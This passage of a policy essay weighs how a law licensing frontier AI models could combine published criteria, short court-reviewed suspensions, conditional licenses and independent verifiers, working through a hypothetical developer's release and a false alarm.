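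One compromise is to let an official act alone for a short time. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI law could let an official suspend a model for 14 days, after which only a court could extend the suspension, for up to 90 days. Blocking the model for longer would require either a new published criterion that the model failed or a vote by the legislature.

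The power to suspend lets officials respond to new risks without waiting for a test. The time limit reduces favoritism because officials must soon convince someone outside the agency.

Even a 14-day suspension can do a lot of harm if it begins on launch day. An official could also start a second suspension when the first ran out, citing a slightly different worry. Or she could call Tern and mention that she was considering a suspension, which might win a concession without leaving a record. The law should therefore require new evidence for a second suspension and make officials log their contacts with applicants.

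A suspension should also apply to every available model with the same ability. Under this rule, officials in June would have had to restrict either every model that could do what Fable did or none of them, which would have given them a strong reason to check other models first.

### Public reasons, secret details

Officials often can't publish everything they know about a dangerous ability, because attackers would read it. But they can publish the reason for a suspension and put the technical details in a classified annex. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they announced weaknesses in cryptography without naming the algorithms.

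Public reasons make favoritism easier to spot, since Tern can compare its treatment with its rival's. Other developers also learn to look for the same ability in their own models. But an official with a weak case could write one vague public sentence and claim that the annex proves it. The law could prevent this by requiring a public summary of the danger and the evidence for it, and by letting a judge and a lawyer with a security clearance read the annex. It could also set a date for publishing the annex unless a judge agreed to keep it secret, since many flaws are harmless to describe once everyone has repaired them.

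### Changing the criteria

A regulator can use what it learns from a suspension to write a new test, and the suspension gives it a deadline for doing so. An interim test could apply to every developer at once and expire after six months unless the regulator had completed the normal process, including public comment. This would greatly shorten the six-month gap in the earlier example. Incumbents could still try to influence an interim test, and they might find it easier because the public would have less time to object.

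Regular reviews catch outdated criteria even when there is no emergency. The July version of FRONTIER required officials to review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year and the bill's compute and spending thresholds every two years. They could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a model trained with fewer operations than the compute threshold of 10²⁶ turned out to be dangerous, officials could only recognize the problem in a review, and Congress would have to pass another law to fix it. The same section required officials to set the thresholds so that they covered dangerous models, which they couldn't do if that meant lowering a threshold.

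An equivalence clause lets an applicant meet a criterion in a way its writers didn't expect, as rocket companies can. For example, if a criterion required the monitoring software that Tern's rival uses, Tern could meet it by proving that its own cheaper method catches just as much misuse. The clause would reduce false refusals and give incumbents less reason to write their own methods into the rules.

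Officials could accept a weak proof from a friend, and large companies can afford more experts to argue that their methods are equivalent. If the regulator had to publish each method it accepted and let everyone use it, a weak proof would at least be visible, and Tern could use a good method without paying to prove it again.

### Licenses with conditions

Besides approving a model for everyone or refusing it, officials could license it for use only on the developer's own servers, or only by certain customers for the first three months. The limited release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners worked much like a conditional license, though without published conditions.

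The earlier example of a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous shows when this is worthwhile. If nobody could undo the release, waiting three months for a conclusive study gave the best average result, 85.5. Suppose officials instead approve the model at once but allow it only on the developer's servers until the study is finished. They can withdraw it quickly if it turns out to be dangerous, which limits the harm to 100. If the conditions reduce the benefit of a safe model by x, the average result is 0.95 × (100 − x) − 0.05 × 100, or 90 − 0.95x. Waiting reduces that benefit by 10, so the conditional license is better if its conditions reduce it by less than about half as much (x below about 4.7).

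Officials can also use conditions to ask for things they couldn't otherwise get. The government's share of chip revenue from China had nothing to do with safety, and a licensing official could ask Tern for free computing power or a new office in the minister's district. A published list of possible conditions would make this harder, particularly if officials had to connect each one to a listed danger. Each condition should also have an end date. Otherwise a limit meant for three months could last for years because nobody wanted to be responsible for removing it.

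### Choosing among verifiers

Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, much of the judgment would move from officials to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors with a government license. Under the July version of FRONTIER, an IVO would apply for its license by sending the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff, how it would get developers to fix problems and how its methods would keep up with the technology. Before granting the license, the department would have to find that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

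Under the bill's standard, an AI model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each IVO would turn this standard into its own competing set of tests, so two developers could face different pass marks.

Only "very large" developers, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need these assessments. Tern would therefore avoid the cost, but no IVO would check a small company's model, even if it was as dangerous as a large company's.

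The Foundation for American Innovation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets goals and private regulators compete to meet them. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, which supports FRONTIER, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and never changing them won't work. The *Washington Examiner* article argued that the government can't run the tests itself because they don't exist yet.

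Some also object to using private verifiers at all. The industry group NetChoice worries about trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate to make independent audits mandatory but let the government set binding standards, whereas FRONTIER would provide the audits without the standards.

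The main risk is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. The Foundation for American Innovation expects them to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But a careful IVO might also be slow and expensive.

Suppose two IVOs would each wrongly pass a dangerous model 5% of the time, and a third would do so 20% of the time. If the regulator assigned IVOs at random, the model would pass 10% of the time. If the developer chose the lenient one, it would pass 20% of the time. If the developer could try all three and keep the first approval, the model would pass about 28% of the time, assuming the IVOs made their mistakes independently.

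Under the July text, the department would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be too risky, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This penalty is strong, but it might take a long time to apply. If the lenient IVO assessed ten models a year and 5% of them were dangerous, it would wrongly approve about one every ten years. The regulator could detect the leniency much sooner by giving each IVO 20 trial models with a dangerous ability planted in them. The lenient IVO would miss four on average, while a stricter one would miss one.

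Who pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator the following year.

An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, by Duflo, Greenstone and others, suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had chosen and paid their own auditors, who often reported dirty factories as clean. The researchers assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. Random assignment would remove most of the competition that supporters of IVOs want, though the regulator could still give more work to the verifiers that did best on planted models.

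### Ten days before release

Suppose Tern plans to let the public download a model in ten days. The model has passed every published test. Then an outside tester finds that it can take over the computers that control water pumps, an ability none of those tests covered.

Under a pure shall-issue license, officials can warn water companies and ask Tern to wait. If Tern refuses, they have to find another law that lets them stop the release, as the government did with export controls in June. Otherwise the model comes out on day 10, and nobody can recall the copies.

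A purely discretionary license lets an official stop the release the day she hears about the problem. That is the best response so far, provided she hears about it and understands it. But Tern doesn't know what it has to fix, and the official has no deadline for telling it.

The mixed license in this example has a closed list of dangers, a 14-day override and a duty to report new abilities within 72 hours (the time that Anthropic's draft gives evaluators to report an imminent risk). It works like this:

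- **Day 3:** The report arrives. An official suspends the release, says publicly that the model can attack industrial equipment and puts the method in a classified annex.
- **Days 4 to 16:** Government testers run 60 trials. Tern's model succeeds in 25, and the best model already on the market succeeds in one.
- **Day 17:** The suspension would end, but a judge sees the results and extends it for 90 days.
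- **Days 18 to 107:** Water companies use the model on Tern's servers to find their own weak points. The regulator publishes an interim test for all developers, and Tern changes its model until it passes.

This works only if the testers can confirm the danger within two weeks. If they can't, the mixed license fails the same way the shall-issue license does, but a week later.

The reporting duty also needs a penalty. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Such a fine could ruin Tern, but a company with billions in revenue might pay it for a few weeks to keep a launch on schedule.

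Now suppose the alarm is false. Tern's rival sends officials a video in which the model takes over a water pump. Much older models could have done the same because the pump's computer still had its factory password, but the rival doesn't mention this.

The shall-issue license now gives the best result, because officials have to ignore the video and Tern releases its model on time. Under the discretionary license, a cautious official might hold the model for months, and one who was friendly with the rival could use the video as an excuse to delay it. Under the mixed license, an official could suspend the model on day 3, but the law would require testers to try the same attack on models already on the market. If they finished by day 6, the official would have to lift the suspension and Tern would lose no time. If they took the full 14 days, Tern would release its model a week late.

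| | Real danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Shall-issue** | Release on day 10, unless Tern agrees to wait or another law applies | Release on day 10 |
| **Discretionary** | Immediate block with no set end | Block for as long as officials choose |
| **Mixed** | Suspension on day 3, which a judge extends on day 17 | Release on day 10, or day 17 at the latest |

A single week's delay might do Tern little harm, but its rival could send a new video before every launch. The law could make complainants sign their evidence, disclose whether they compete with the applicant, and pay a fine if they knowingly mislead officials. The fine shouldn't apply to honest mistakes, because competitors are among the people most likely to understand a real danger.

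### Overrides that become routine

The best argument against short suspensions is that each does so little harm that officials could justify using them too often. In the earlier example, a three-month delay reduced a safe model's benefit from 100 to 90, so a week's delay would reduce it by about 0.8. Releasing a dangerous model that nobody could recall did harm of 1,000. If a week's suspension reliably shows whether a model is dangerous, it is justified whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 in 1,300. An official who followed this calculation would suspend a model after almost any complaint. With four updates a year, Tern might then face four suspensions, and its shall-issue license would become a discretionary one with a 14-day limit.

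American emergency powers show how a temporary measure can last for decades. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one emergency over Iran in force since 1979 by renewing it every year. The president both holds the power and decides whether to extend it, so extending an AI override should require someone else's approval. Even that might not prevent routine extensions, because judges often defer to officials on national security, and a judge with two weeks to understand a new model might extend nearly every suspension. A yearly limit on suspensions without a court order would force officials to save them for the most serious alarms, but they could run out in a bad year.

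The opposite objection is that some dangers last much longer than any short time limit. Replacing a weak encryption algorithm everywhere, for example, could take years. In American drug law, a temporary ban outlasted its original limit, but only because Congress acted before each deadline. The Drug Enforcement Administration used a temporary power in 2018 to ban a family of chemicals related to fentanyl for two years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2025.

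Understaffing could make both problems worse. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the July bill's definitions creates the office that would have to write most of the bill's rules. An agency without enough testers would ask for more extensions or let suspensions lapse because it hadn't finished its work.

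A legislature also has to decide what happens if time runs out before it or a court has acted. For a model on the developer's own servers, release with monitoring is a reasonable default, since officials can still withdraw it. For a downloadable model, the case is stronger for keeping the block until a judge rules, with the government paying Tern's costs if the alarm proves false.
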